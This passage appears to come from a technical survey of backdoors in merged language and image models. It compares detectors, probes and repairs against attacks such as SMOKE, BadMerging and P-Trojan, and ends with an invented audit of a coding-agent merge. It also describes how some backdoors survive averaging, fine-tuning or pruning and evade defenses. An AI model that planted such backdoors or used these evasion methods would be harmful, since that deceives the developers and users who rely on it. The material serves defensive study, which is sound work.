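The base models are a useful control because they have no planted backdoor. BEAT's AUROC on them was still 75% for Qwen and 71% for Gemma. BEAT measures any change in the answers, including a refusal in different words, and a strange phrase at the end of a request may be enough to cause such a change. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny but consistent difference can raise it a lot. A developer who gets 75% on a merged model should run the same test on the base model before suspecting a backdoor.

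The ConfGuard scores also come from a modified version of the detector. Chen and colleagues adapted it to look for harmful compliance instead of a fixed text, and they lowered its thresholds to a probability of 0.9 and a run of five tokens. Answers that differ for every request probably contain fewer long stretches of near-certainty. A developer who uses ConfGuard's original settings can't count on the same results for this kind of backdoor.

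The results differed when Chen and colleagues tested a backdoor that already works before merging, their version of Merge Hijacking adapted to produce harmful answers. ConfGuard's F1 on the candidates was 88% for Llama and 83% for Gemma, so a platform could have detected the backdoor before any merge. BEAT did worse than chance, at 39% and 33%, because the candidates complied with about 60% of harmful requests even without the trigger, leaving few refusals for BEAT to use.

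### These tests included the trigger

In Chen and colleagues' BEAT experiment, half of the requests contained the trigger. A developer checking the Qwen merge before release would have only requests without it. BEAT would attach each of these to the probe, the model would still refuse, and BEAT would raise few alarms. The developer couldn't calculate an AUROC either, because that requires triggered inputs to compare with clean ones. The score of 100% on the Qwen merge shows that BEAT can detect the trigger when a request contains it, but not that an auditor could have found the trigger before release.

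BEAT and ConfGuard are therefore more useful as monitors after release than as tests before it. If the attacker sends a triggered request to the merged model, BEAT will probably flag it. A developer who keeps flagged messages then has one that contains the trigger, and can find the trigger by removing parts of the message one at a time until the model refuses again. This protects only the copy that the developer runs, not copies that other people download and run without a detector.

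BEAT could still help before release if an offline search has produced a list of suspicious phrases. The developer can attach each phrase to the probe and see whether the model stops refusing. Testing 50 phrases would take only about 5,000 tokens of output. But the test can only confirm a trigger that is already on the list.

### Paraphrasing and CleanGen

A developer can also try to stop a backdoor without detecting it first, either by rewriting the model's input or by correcting its output. Yuan and colleagues tried both on merged Llama-3-8B models containing the Merge Hijacking backdoor.

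The paraphrasing defense used GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite every input before it reached the merged model, in the hope of removing the trigger. CleanGen works on the output, comparing the merged model's probability for each token with that of a second, trusted model. If the merged model gives a token a far higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's choice.

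The table shows the results in percent. Without a defense, the backdoor worked every time on all three tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, no defense | Backdoor success, paraphrasing | Accuracy, paraphrasing | Backdoor success, CleanGen | Accuracy, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 74.4 | 39.4 | 74.0 | 0 | 65.2 |
| Judging whether a sentence answers a question | 84.6 | 38.4 | 83.2 | 0 | 59.4 |
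| Recognising hate speech | 84.8 | 45.0 | 82.8 | 0 | 56.8 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to accuracy, but the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. Paraphrasing fails when the rewritten text keeps the trigger. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the trigger, the rare word "MG", was in the middle of a list of judges' names, and the paraphrase dropped it. In another, it came straight after "Reply with", and the paraphrase kept it, apparently as part of the instruction. A topic or task used as a trigger would probably survive more often, since a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

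Rewriting 3,000 inputs took 288 minutes, or nearly six seconds each, which is a long time for a defense that lets two in five triggered inputs through.

CleanGen stopped the fixed output completely, but accuracy on the hate speech task fell to 56.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The trusted model in this test had been fine-tuned to sort news articles, so it was probably a poor source of replacement answers for the other tasks. CleanGen needs a trusted model that is good at everything the merged model does, and a developer who had one would have little reason to merge. Merging the same candidates without the suspect one might produce a better trusted model, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

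CleanGen was also much weaker when the backdoor made the model give the wrong label instead of a fixed word. The backdoor still worked 70% to 72% of the time, down from about 96%. A wrong label such as "not equivalent" is a normal answer to the question, so the trusted model may also give it a fairly high probability, and CleanGen would then not flag it.

In the ConfGuard experiments, CleanGen made answers take 2.4 times as long and needed about 7 gigabytes of extra memory for the second model. Wang and colleagues also used it as a detector by flagging answers that it had changed substantially. On Llama, it caught between 71% and 94% of the attacker's outputs on average, but on common-sense questions it wrongly flagged more than half of the clean answers.

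### Probes on internal activations

A developer who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. A linear probe checks these numbers for a particular pattern. (It is unrelated to BEAT's probe, which is a harmful request.) Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique", but reports that far more elaborate maps of a model's internal features have generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

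Suppose a model has three neurons. Their average activations are (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) when the model is doing something harmful and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) when it isn't. The difference, (0.6, 0, 0.3), is the probe's direction. To score a new input, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) score 0.42 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.51, while (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.09. The second neuron doesn't affect the score, however active it is, because its average activation is the same in both cases. The calculation adds almost no compute to running the model.

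Anthropic researchers tried this on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents* in an April 2024 post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They built the probe's direction from generic question-and-answer pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Although the probe needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, it separated prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that didn't with an AUROC above 99%.

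The result is impressive for such a simple method, but it concerns backdoors that one group of researchers planted in similar ways. They left open whether their training had made the bad behaviour unusually easy to read from the activations. A backdoor that inserts an advertisement, or one that responds to the length of a conversation, might not activate anything linked to danger in the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors to evade comparisons of internal activity, which is another reason not to assume that a probe will work on kinds of attack it hasn't been tested on.

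A probe also needs a clean model as a control. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict input length from activations, and it worked well on a clean model too.

Merging changes the activations, so a direction that a developer calculated on a candidate may not fit the merged model, and recalculating it there is safer. Before the merge, a probe for harmful behaviour should find little in a candidate like SMOKE's, which refuses even when the trigger is present. The candidate may still recognise the trigger without acting on it. A probe for that recognition might work, but building one would normally require knowing the trigger.

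### Turning activations into text

A linear probe tests for one property chosen in advance. Newer tools translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences, which could in principle reveal problems that nobody was looking for. For example, a reviewer would have reason to investigate if a merged model's answer looked normal but the translation mentioned a hidden instruction or a plan to send data elsewhere.

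According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team considers translation into text tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

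Activation translators are further from being practical for someone merging downloaded models. Anthropic uses its monitors on models it trained itself, whereas this developer would need a translator that works on the activations of a newly merged model. The translator would also have only the activations that a given input produces, so if nobody sends the trigger during an audit, the translation will most likely describe normal behavior.

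## Weakening or removing a backdoor

A monitor protects only the copy of a model it runs on, and a scan can miss a trigger. A developer may therefore want to weaken any backdoor that might be in a merged model, even without finding it.

The simplest way to weaken or remove a backdoor is to leave a suspect model out of the merge. A developer who doesn't suspect any particular model has to rely on the merging method or on repairing the models.

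### The "free lunch" proposal

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed defending against backdoors by averaging a suspect model's weights with those of other models that share its base. The method needs no training, data or knowledge of the trigger. They call the protection a free bonus because developers already merge models for other reasons.

In their main test, they fine-tuned five copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each copy had a different trigger that made it answer "negative". They then averaged the copies in various combinations. The table gives each trigger's attack success rate in percent.

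| Trigger | No defense | Averaged with one clean model | All five averaged with one clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Words swapped for synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of negative reviews | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

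The last column is the control, a clean model, which also calls some of the triggered reviews negative, partly by ordinary mistake and probably also because some triggers change the wording of the review. Averaging six models brought each backdoor's success rate to within about 11 points of the clean model's rate. Leaving the clean model out of the average made little difference, with success rates between 4.0% and 48.6%. Averaging can therefore work as a defense even if every model has a backdoor, provided the triggers differ.

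Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.0% after averaging, slightly higher than for any of the five models alone. On three other tasks, accuracy changed by a point or less. The attack's average success rate fell from 91.0% to 2.8% for sorting news articles, from 98.9% to 26.5% for judging whether a sentence answers a question, and from 96.8% to 50.5% for recognising offensive posts, where even a clean model's rate was 42.4%. Another defense, which filters out suspicious inputs, did better on the last two tasks, at 3.2% and 27.2%, but it needs clean examples.

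The lunch was free because all six models had learned the same task. Suppose N models have task vectors of equal length, and each pair has a cosine similarity of c. The share of one model's task vector that remains in the average, measured along its original direction, is

(1 + (N − 1)c) / N

Pawlak and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.55 for models that share a task. At that similarity, the formula shows that averaging six models leaves 63% of each model's learned skill. A backdoor that only one of the six has learned, and that is unrelated to the others' changes, shrinks to a sixth, or 17%. Zhang and colleagues put the similarity at 0.042 for models with different tasks. The formula then leaves only 20% of the skill, so averaging weakens the skill almost as much as the backdoor.

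Most people who merge models want to combine different skills, so the film review experiment doesn't represent their situation well.

### Averaging against SMOKE

Chen and colleagues tested averaging against SMOKE, their attack in which a false safety model carries a backdoor that activates only when the model is merged. They merged this model with one to six others, using equal weights. In a separate test on Qwen-3.5-9B, they added every task vector at full strength (λ = 1.0). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each merged model complied with.

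| Models in the merge | λ when averaging | Averaged, trigger | Full strength, no trigger | Full strength, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 91.67 | 0.00 | 95.83 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 87.50 | 0.00 | 95.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.67 | 0.00 | 95.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.17 | 0.00 | 95.00 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 24.17 | 95.00 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 92.50 | 93.33 |

Averaging two or three models, a common size for a merge, hardly protected the developer. Adding a fourth provided most of the protection, and with six the backdoor disappeared. The averaged models also refused every harmful request that didn't contain the trigger.

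Adding more models' vectors at full strength, by contrast, did not weaken the backdoor, and from the sixth model onward the merged model began to lose its ordinary safety.

Adding task vectors at full strength moves the weights much farther than averaging them. If seven task vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their sum is √7, or about 2.6, times as long as one of them, and their average is 0.38 times as long. The full-strength merge therefore ends up much farther from the base model than any candidate did, and nobody has tested its refusals there.

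Chen and colleagues acknowledge that λ = 1.0 may have caused some of the loss of safety. They argue that the setting is realistic because developers often add one model at a time to an existing merge, and may add a safety model last. A developer who works this way could lose the merge's safety without any attacker, although an ordinary safety test would reveal the loss.

The averaging result is encouraging, but the attacker didn't design the backdoor to survive averaging. Chen and colleagues suggest that amplifying the most important changes could help it survive at low coefficients. Other attacks already survive at low coefficients. BadMerging, for example, often survived when Pawlak and colleagues averaged ten models, so six models isn't a safe minimum.

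### What averaging costs

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from averaging six image models with different tasks, one of which had a BadMerging backdoor. The backdoor still worked 96.39% of the time after averaging. The averaged model's accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 83.2% for the six separate models on their own tasks.

The loss was uneven. Accuracy at recognising pet breeds fell only from 88.1% to 86.1%, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 97.8% to 45.1%, and on traffic signs from 94.3% to 33.1%. A developer who tested only pet-breed recognition would have concluded that averaging barely reduced accuracy.

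Merging doesn't always lower accuracy this much. Zhu and colleagues got an average accuracy of 63.6% with Task Arithmetic, while Zhang and colleagues got about 76% with the same algorithm on the same six tasks. Differences in the candidates' fine-tuning probably explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues don't report coding or language scores for their averaged models, so it isn't known how much skill remained in the six- and seven-model merges that removed SMOKE.

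Lowering only a suspect candidate's coefficient would spare the other skills, but Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that it could cost the candidate's own.

### Restricting the merge to safer weights

In safety-aware subspace methods, the developer applies a mask that lets some weight changes into the merged model and blocks others, rather than shrinking every change equally as averaging does. The mask restricts the weights to changing in a limited set of directions, called a subspace. In the earlier two-weight example, a mask of (1, 0) would keep the candidates' changes to the first weight and leave the second at its base value.

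Pawlak and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues (2025, not the group behind BadBone) with a method of this kind, which confines the merged weights to regions that are less susceptible to attack. Those regions are hard to identify without knowing the trigger. A backdoor and a useful skill can also depend on the same weights, and then any mask that blocks the backdoor will damage the skill. Zhu and colleagues didn't include the method in their comparison of defenses, so their results don't show how it ranks against the two methods below.

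### Subtracting an estimated backdoor

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's backdoor vector can't subtract it. Pawlak and colleagues suggest subtracting a substitute vector, because backdoors planted by different people have something in common.

The developer chooses a simple trigger, such as a white square, and any labelled set of pictures. They fine-tune two copies of the base model, one with the trigger planted and one clean. The difference between the copies is an estimated backdoor vector, which the developer subtracts from the merge:

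repaired model = merged model − k × (copy with planted trigger − clean copy)

where k sets the strength of the repair. The method is called injection backdoor vector subtraction. It doesn't require the attacker's data, trigger or target class.

Subtracting an estimated backdoor vector can work better the more closely the estimate matches the real one. If their cosine similarity is s, the best possible subtraction still leaves √(1 − s²) of the real vector's length. Pawlak and colleagues measured an average similarity between BadMerging vectors and conventional ones of 0.50 on pictures of everyday objects (CIFAR100) and 0.67 on photographs (ImageNet100). At those similarities, subtraction leaves at least 86% and 74% of the length, respectively.

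In experiments, the reductions were modest, as predicted. In ten-model merges for a single task, subtracting the white-square vector reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27.3% to 20.7% on everyday objects and from 84.0% to 66.8% on photographs. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Subtracting the vector for a different planted trigger worked slightly better, reducing the success rates to 16.6% and 65.3%.

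The method had much less effect when the attacker had combined several backdoors before uploading the model. On photographs, the attack's success rate stayed above 99.8% with either trigger. On everyday objects, it fell from 97.2% to 94.7% with the white square and to 89.2% with the other trigger.

Pawlak and colleagues note that their work assumes task vectors add together in a roughly linear way. They tested subtraction only on image models.

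### The feature-space method

Zhu and colleagues argue that subtraction fails because the weights that carry a backdoor are hard to separate from those that carry useful skills. Their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), was published in June 2026 and works mainly on features, the numbers a model computes from a picture just before it chooses a label.

The developer starts with the merged model, the base model and 10,000 labelled pictures, which needn't belong to any of the merged tasks. LFPM first learns to separate the features that predict the correct label from those that don't, which take up 16 of the 512 directions.

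LFPM then learns a pattern to stand in for the unknown trigger. When combined with a picture, the pattern should change the second part of the merged model's features as much as possible. It also has to leave the first part of the base model's features alone, so that the picture keeps its meaning. LFPM also encourages the pattern to push different pictures toward the same features, as backdoor triggers tend to do.

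Next, LFPM trains an extra model from the base. The extra model learns to give the correct label with or without the pattern, including slightly altered patterns chosen to cause the most trouble. During this training, LFPM blends the extra model's features with the merged model's, because the two will eventually become one. The last step is another merge:

repaired model = base + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × extra task vector

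Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM, the attack that amplifies a LoRA backdoor.

Blending features is a reasonable rehearsal for blending weights only if the two give similar results. For two models a distance d apart, the gap between them is at most

α(1 − α)Hd²/2

where H limits how sharply the features curve between the models. The limit is largest at α = 0.5 and shrinks toward either end. After training, Zhu and colleagues found that the approximation held only from about α = 0.6 upward. The setting they used against BadMerging falls just outside that range, so the experiments are better evidence for it than the theory is.

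They compared LFPM with subtraction on six-task merges made by Task Arithmetic. The table gives backdoor success and average accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Backdoor, no defense | Accuracy, no defense | Backdoor, subtraction | Accuracy, subtraction | Backdoor, LFPM | Accuracy, LFPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 98.42 | 63.62 | 64.18 | 42.85 | 0.49 | 58.67 |
| LoBAM | 86.12 | 58.36 | 8.56 | 38.77 | 3.84 | 54.45 |
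| BadMerging, larger CLIP model | 85.01 | 64.98 | 90.26 | 58.68 | 0.89 | 61.93 |

Subtraction reduced accuracy far more here than in Pawlak and colleagues' original tests, and it made the backdoor slightly stronger on the larger model. The results aren't directly comparable, because a rival group chose the settings here and merged models for six tasks, while the original tests merged ten models for one task. Still, a developer can't assume that accuracy will fall by only the half point Pawlak and colleagues reported.

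LFPM lowered average accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, but accuracy fell more on some tasks. Against BadMerging, it fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but didn't change on everyday objects.

LFPM also cut how often the trigger changed the merged model's answers on tasks the attacker wasn't targeting, from 69.6% to 9.9%. It lowered the attack's success rate to about 1% on merges made by simple averaging, TIES and DELLA. When a merge contained two malicious candidates with different targets, the attack success rates fell to 0.68% for cars and 9.84% for a ten-class task, where random guessing would give 10%.

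Part of the improvement could come from dilution, since an α of 0.5 halves everything the original merge had learned. In the same experiment, the backdoor's success rate was 1.13% after the full LFPM method and 39.93% after a version without the steps that blend the two models during training. Assuming both versions used the same α, dilution alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to evade LFPM by making triggered features resemble those of ordinary pictures in the target class, so that the two are harder to separate. The backdoor's success rate after the defense rose only from 0.49% to 2.38%. This is reassuring, though other researchers may be more likely than LFPM's designers to find an attack that defeats it.

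The repair took 19 minutes on the test hardware and used about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. Subtraction took 3.7 hours because it requires training two models. All these tests used image models. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a pattern combined with a picture, and their correct answer is rarely a single label, so someone merging language models can't use LFPM without changing it.

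### Pruning, fine-tuning and CROW

Three more general repairs do apply to language models. Chen and colleagues tried each of them on SMOKE.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. One study pruned the 10% of weights in each layer that were closest to zero, which requires no training. These weights usually contribute little to the model's normal performance, but a fragile backdoor may depend on them.

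Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. Chen and colleagues trained for one pass over 200 examples, none of which contained the trigger.

CROW, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, also trains the model, but its aim is to keep activations consistent from layer to layer, even when CROW adds small disturbances chosen to be as disruptive as possible. A trigger that suddenly redirects the model partway through its layers should then lose its effect. Chen and colleagues gave CROW 100 general examples and 100 safety examples.

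### Repair before or after the merge

A developer can repair the suspect candidate before merging it, or repair the merged model. Chen and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen-3.5-9B, merging the false safety model with a coding model. The table gives the percentage of triggered harmful requests that the merged model complied with.

| Repair | When | Task Arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
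| None | – | 95.83 | 95.00 | 95.00 |
| Pruning | Before merging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pruning | After merging | 25.00 | 81.67 | 2.50 |
| CROW | Before merging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CROW | After merging | 0.00 | 89.17 | 0.00 |
| Safety fine-tuning | Before merging | 94.16 | 94.17 | 95.00 |
| Safety fine-tuning | After merging | 25.00 | 20.00 | 3.33 |

Pruning and CROW worked completely when applied before the merge. The candidate already refused every triggered request before it was repaired, so the effect of the repair was visible only after merging. Both repairs may have moved the candidate to a position from which the merge no longer carried it across the safety boundary described earlier.

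Safety fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. It raised the candidate's compliance with triggered requests from 0% to 95.83%, even before any merge. The candidate still refused every request without the trigger, so the developer's usual safety test would have missed the harm.

The damage became more visible after merging. The model merged from the fine-tuned candidate complied with 8.33% of requests without the trigger under Task Arithmetic, 32.50% under DARE and 63.33% under TIES. Without any repair, the rate was zero under all three methods.

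Fine-tuning worked much better on the finished merge, where it cut the attack's success rate to between 3.33% and 25%. The backdoor was active by then, which may be why training on refusals weakened it, even though the training examples still didn't include the trigger. At 25%, the attack still succeeded on 30 of 120 harmful requests.

Pruning and CROW both failed after a TIES merge, although CROW had worked perfectly with the other two merging algorithms. Chen and colleagues suspect that the way TIES handles signs is the cause, but they didn't test this. A repair that works with one merging algorithm may not work with another, so a developer who switches algorithms can't rely on earlier tests.

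On these figures, the best order is to prune the candidate or apply CROW before merging and fine-tune for safety afterward. Chen and colleagues didn't test the two stages together. Their results come from one attack, one base model and one partner model, and they call this part of their work preliminary. Their references include a separate attack designed to exploit pruning, so pruning can carry its own risk.

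The experiments measured only compliance with harmful requests. Any of these repairs might also have lowered the coding score, so a developer should measure it again before using the repaired model.

Without the trigger, a developer can't measure the rates in the table. The developer could instead plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a private copy of a candidate, then repair and merge that copy in the same way. If the planted backdoor survives, the repair is too weak. If it disappears, that is evidence that the repair works on that kind of backdoor, but an attacker may have built a more durable one.

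### Backdoors that outlast fine-tuning

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor, called P-Trojan, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their attacker acts only before the model's release and doesn't know how users will train it later. An honest user then fine-tunes the model in two rounds. The first uses clean examples of the task the backdoor targets, which should be the worst case for the attacker, and the second uses tasks from other fields.

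Earlier attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of this. In tests on models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, P-Trojan kept over 99% without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

Each step of fine-tuning changes the model in the direction that most reduces its error on the training examples. If that direction conflicts with the one that maintains the backdoor, the backdoor fades. P-Trojan uses a trigger for which the two directions largely agree, so a user who fine-tunes the model on its normal task also reinforces the backdoor.

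Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with a conventional backdoor after clean fine-tuning on film reviews.

| Backdoor | Similarity of the two directions | Success before fine-tuning, % | Success after fine-tuning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.20 | 100 | 70 |
| P-Trojan | 0.60 | 100 | 100 |

Their theory puts a limit on how much fine-tuning can increase the backdoor's error, meaning how badly it produces the attacker's output. In simplified form,

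increase in error ≤ aD² − bDs

where D is the largest distance that fine-tuning may move the weights, s is the similarity of the two directions, and a and b are positive constants. The limit applies only if the model stays at least as good at the targeted task.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and D is 0.4. With the conventional backdoor's similarity of 0.20, the limit is 0.16 − 0.08 = +0.08, so the backdoor may weaken. With P-Trojan's 0.60, the limit is 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08, so the backdoor must get stronger. If fine-tuning moves the weights twice as far, P-Trojan's limit becomes 0.64 − 0.48 = +0.16. Heavier training might therefore remove the backdoor, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, and the extra training could also harm the model's other skills.

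Some users try to protect those skills by mixing old training examples with new ones or by freezing part of the model. Cui and colleagues found that these methods also help preserve the backdoor, as long as the model remains good at the targeted task.

The P-Trojan experiments used single models, so whether the backdoor survives a merge is unknown. But the results weaken the case for treating fine-tuning as a reliable repair. The 3% to 25% that remained after fine-tuning the SMOKE merges came from an attack not designed to resist further training.

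### The methods compared

The percentages in the table are attack success rates with the trigger present.

| Method | Stage | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | During the merge | Brought Arora and colleagues' text backdoors close to a clean model's rate; stopped SMOKE with six or seven models | SMOKE at 88% to 92% with two or three models; BadMerging at 96% with six; can dilute skills badly |
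| Safety-aware subspace | During the merge | Missing from Zhu and colleagues' comparison | Effect on skills and backdoors not established here |
| Subtracting an estimated backdoor | After the merge | BadMerging down from 84% to about 66% on photographs | Little effect on combined backdoors; lost about 20 points of accuracy in a rival group's tests |
| LFPM | After the merge | BadMerging down from 98% to 0.5% | Large accuracy losses on some tasks; image models only |
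| Pruning | Before the merge | SMOKE at 0% | Tested on one attack and one pair of models |
| Pruning | After the merge | SMOKE at 2.5% to 25% under DARE and Task Arithmetic | SMOKE at 82% under TIES |
| CROW | Before the merge | SMOKE at 0% | Tested on one attack and one pair of models |
| CROW | After the merge | SMOKE at 0% under DARE and Task Arithmetic | SMOKE at 89% under TIES |
| Safety fine-tuning | Before the merge | No benefit against SMOKE | Activated the backdoor in the candidate, at 96% |
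| Safety fine-tuning | After the merge | SMOKE at 3% to 25% | Incomplete; P-Trojan survived clean fine-tuning in single models |

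## An audit of a merge from first download to release

No check or repair described so far catches every backdoor, so a team has to combine several and decide in advance what each result will mean. In this invented example, a software company wants a coding agent that can edit files and run commands in its repositories. Its team plans to merge three 8-billion-parameter models with the same base: a coding model from a large AI company, a terminal model (trained to work through a command line) from a university group, and a safety model from an individual whose account is four months old. The team will deploy an 8-bit copy of the merged model.

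Before running any tests, the team writes down which results would stop the process, because people who have already seen a promising merge may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

| Step | Evidence the team records | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each candidate | Publisher, version, base model, hash or signature, file scan, weight comparison, trigger scan, test scores beside the base model's | Unknown base or ingredients; wrong hash; malicious code; a weight anomaly that nobody can explain |
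| Fix the settings | Algorithm, coefficients, software version, random seed | A change after testing, which sends the team back to this step |
| Merge | Hash of the merged file, independent recalculation of its weights | A difference larger than rounding error |
| Test the file to be deployed | Hash of the 8-bit file, skill and safety scores, every command the agent ran | Compliance with more than 15% of harmful requests; an unexplained command; a phrase that switches the model's behaviour |
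| Leave out one candidate at a time | The same tests on three further merges | A candidate that makes harmful behaviour more common |
| Release, repair or discard | The decision, the person responsible, known gaps, the version to return to | Any of the results above, if still unresolved |

### Accepting the candidates

The team rejects the terminal model almost immediately. Its model card describes it as a merge of "several strong models" without naming them, so the team can't inspect the component models or find a fair baseline for comparing its weights. The publisher doesn't answer an email, and the team switches to an ordinary fine-tune of the same base.

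The coding model has a valid signature, but the weight scan flags it. Its publisher made it with a rank-16 LoRA adapter, while the team had set the scanner's threshold using full fine-tunes. The model looks normal compared with clean rank-16 adapters. The team accepts it and keeps the original alarm in the record.

The safety model passes every scan and refuses every harmful request, even after the team quantises it to 8 bits. Its only oddity is a coding score nine points below the base model's. The false safety model built by Chen and colleagues similarly scored 60.1% on coding, against 69.4% for its Llama base, and 49.75% on multilingual questions, against 56.75%. But specialist models without backdoors lose skills too, and the coding model in the same experiments dropped from 56.75% to 52.3% on the multilingual questions. The team notes the low score and accepts the model.

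### How little one scan settles

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the team's scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real share of backdoored models. The table shows the expected results of scanning a million candidates, first with the 90% detection rate and then with a 5% rate for backdoors that are inactive before merging.

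| Backdoors and scan result | Backdoored models | Clean models | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Active, passed | 100 | 949,050 | 0.01% |
| Inactive, flagged | 50 | 49,950 | 0.1% |
| Inactive, passed | 950 | 949,050 | 0.1% |

With active backdoors, a flagged model is still about 98% likely to be clean, so the team was right to investigate the coding model instead of accusing its publisher. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.01%, but that figure is low mainly because of the assumption that backdoors are rare.

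If a backdoor is inactive, the scanner flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so a pass leaves the chance of a backdoor unchanged at 0.1%. The safety model's clean scans may be equally uninformative.

The Lazarus detector built by Zeng and colleagues has a 91.4% detection rate and a 9.7% false-alarm rate. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, and every backdoor were a Lazarus edit, a model it flagged would have a 0.9% chance of being backdoored. That is half the figure in the table because the false-alarm rate is about twice as high.

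A further scan helps most if its mistakes differ from those of earlier scans. If a second scanner had the same 90% and 5% rates and its errors were independent, two alarms would raise the chance of a backdoor to about 24%, and a third independent alarm would raise it to about 85%. Two weight scanners that both react to LoRA adapters would flag many of the same clean models, so the second alarm would add little evidence. A trigger scan is a better follow-up to a weight scan because it relies on different evidence.

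The starting figure of one in 1,000 is also hard to justify. By the 3/n rule, someone would have to inspect about 3,000 randomly chosen models, with a method that misses no backdoors, and find none to be 95% confident that the real share is below one in 1,000. If each candidate had a one in 1,000 chance of being backdoored, a merge of three would have about a 0.3% chance of including at least one backdoored model.

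### Fixing the settings and merging

The team chooses simple averaging because it gives good coding scores in a trial. The team doesn't rely on averaging to protect against backdoors, since the SMOKE backdoor in Chen and colleagues' false safety model survived a three-model average. If the team later changes a coefficient, it will have a new model, and the earlier test results will no longer apply.

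The team merges the models on its own computer. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, warns that attackers can exploit shared services for merging models or converting their formats.

Simple averaging is ordinary arithmetic, so the team can check the merge exactly. On another computer, it recalculates

base + ⅓ × (coding vector + terminal vector + safety vector)

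and subtracts the result from the merged file. Only tiny rounding differences should remain. Anything larger means that the software made a mistake or that someone altered the file. With DARE, the team would also need the random seed, because a different seed drops different weight changes. This check confirms only that the merged file contains what the team meant to put in it. If a candidate has a backdoor, the correct calculation includes that too.

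### Testing the file that people will use

The team quantises the merged model to 8 bits and records the new file's hash so it can later confirm that the company's servers are running the file it tested. It then runs the main tests on both this copy and the full-precision version. If the two behave differently, quantisation is the likely cause.

The tests cover coding, terminal work and 400 harmful requests. An AI judge scores the answers to the harmful requests because keyword scoring can miss harmful answers. The team also takes the recurring strings that its trigger scans extracted from each candidate and places each one before and after a sample of the harmful requests.

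Published triggers include dates, server errors and long conversations, so the team repeats some terminal tasks with the test computer's clock set to future dates, with failed connections and with long conversation histories. A reviewer checks whether the task succeeded and also reads the commands, because an agent could finish the job and still send a file somewhere it shouldn't.

The 8-bit model does well on coding and terminal work, and none of the strings changes its behaviour. It complies with 54 of the 400 harmful requests, or 13.5%. The base model complies with 12%, so the team had set its limit at 15%, and the merged model passes.

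### Leaving out one candidate at a time

The team then makes three more merges, each with one candidate replaced by the base model. The base model's task vector is zero, so it contributes nothing, and the other two candidates keep their coefficients of one third. Averaging only the two remaining candidates would raise their coefficients to one half, and the team would not be able to tell whether a change in behaviour came from the missing candidate or the larger coefficients. The team quantises all three merges the same way as the original. The results below are invented.

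| Merge | Coding tasks solved, % | Terminal tasks completed, % | Harmful requests complied with, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three candidates | 71 | 46 | 54 |
| Without the coding model | 62 | 45 | 49 |
| Without the terminal model | 70 | 31 | 51 |
| Without the safety model | 73 | 47 | 14 |

The coding and terminal models each contribute the skill the team wanted, but the safety model makes the merge less safe. Leaving it out of the merge lowers compliance with harmful requests from 13.5% to 3.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The team stops the process because of this result, even though the full merge had passed the safety test.

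Chen and colleagues' data include a real version of this comparison, because they made clean merges using the base model in place of the malicious candidate. The table shows the percentage of 120 harmful requests that their three-model Task Arithmetic merges complied with, according to keyword scoring.

| Model family | No trigger, with malicious model | No trigger, without it | Trigger, with malicious model | Trigger, without it |
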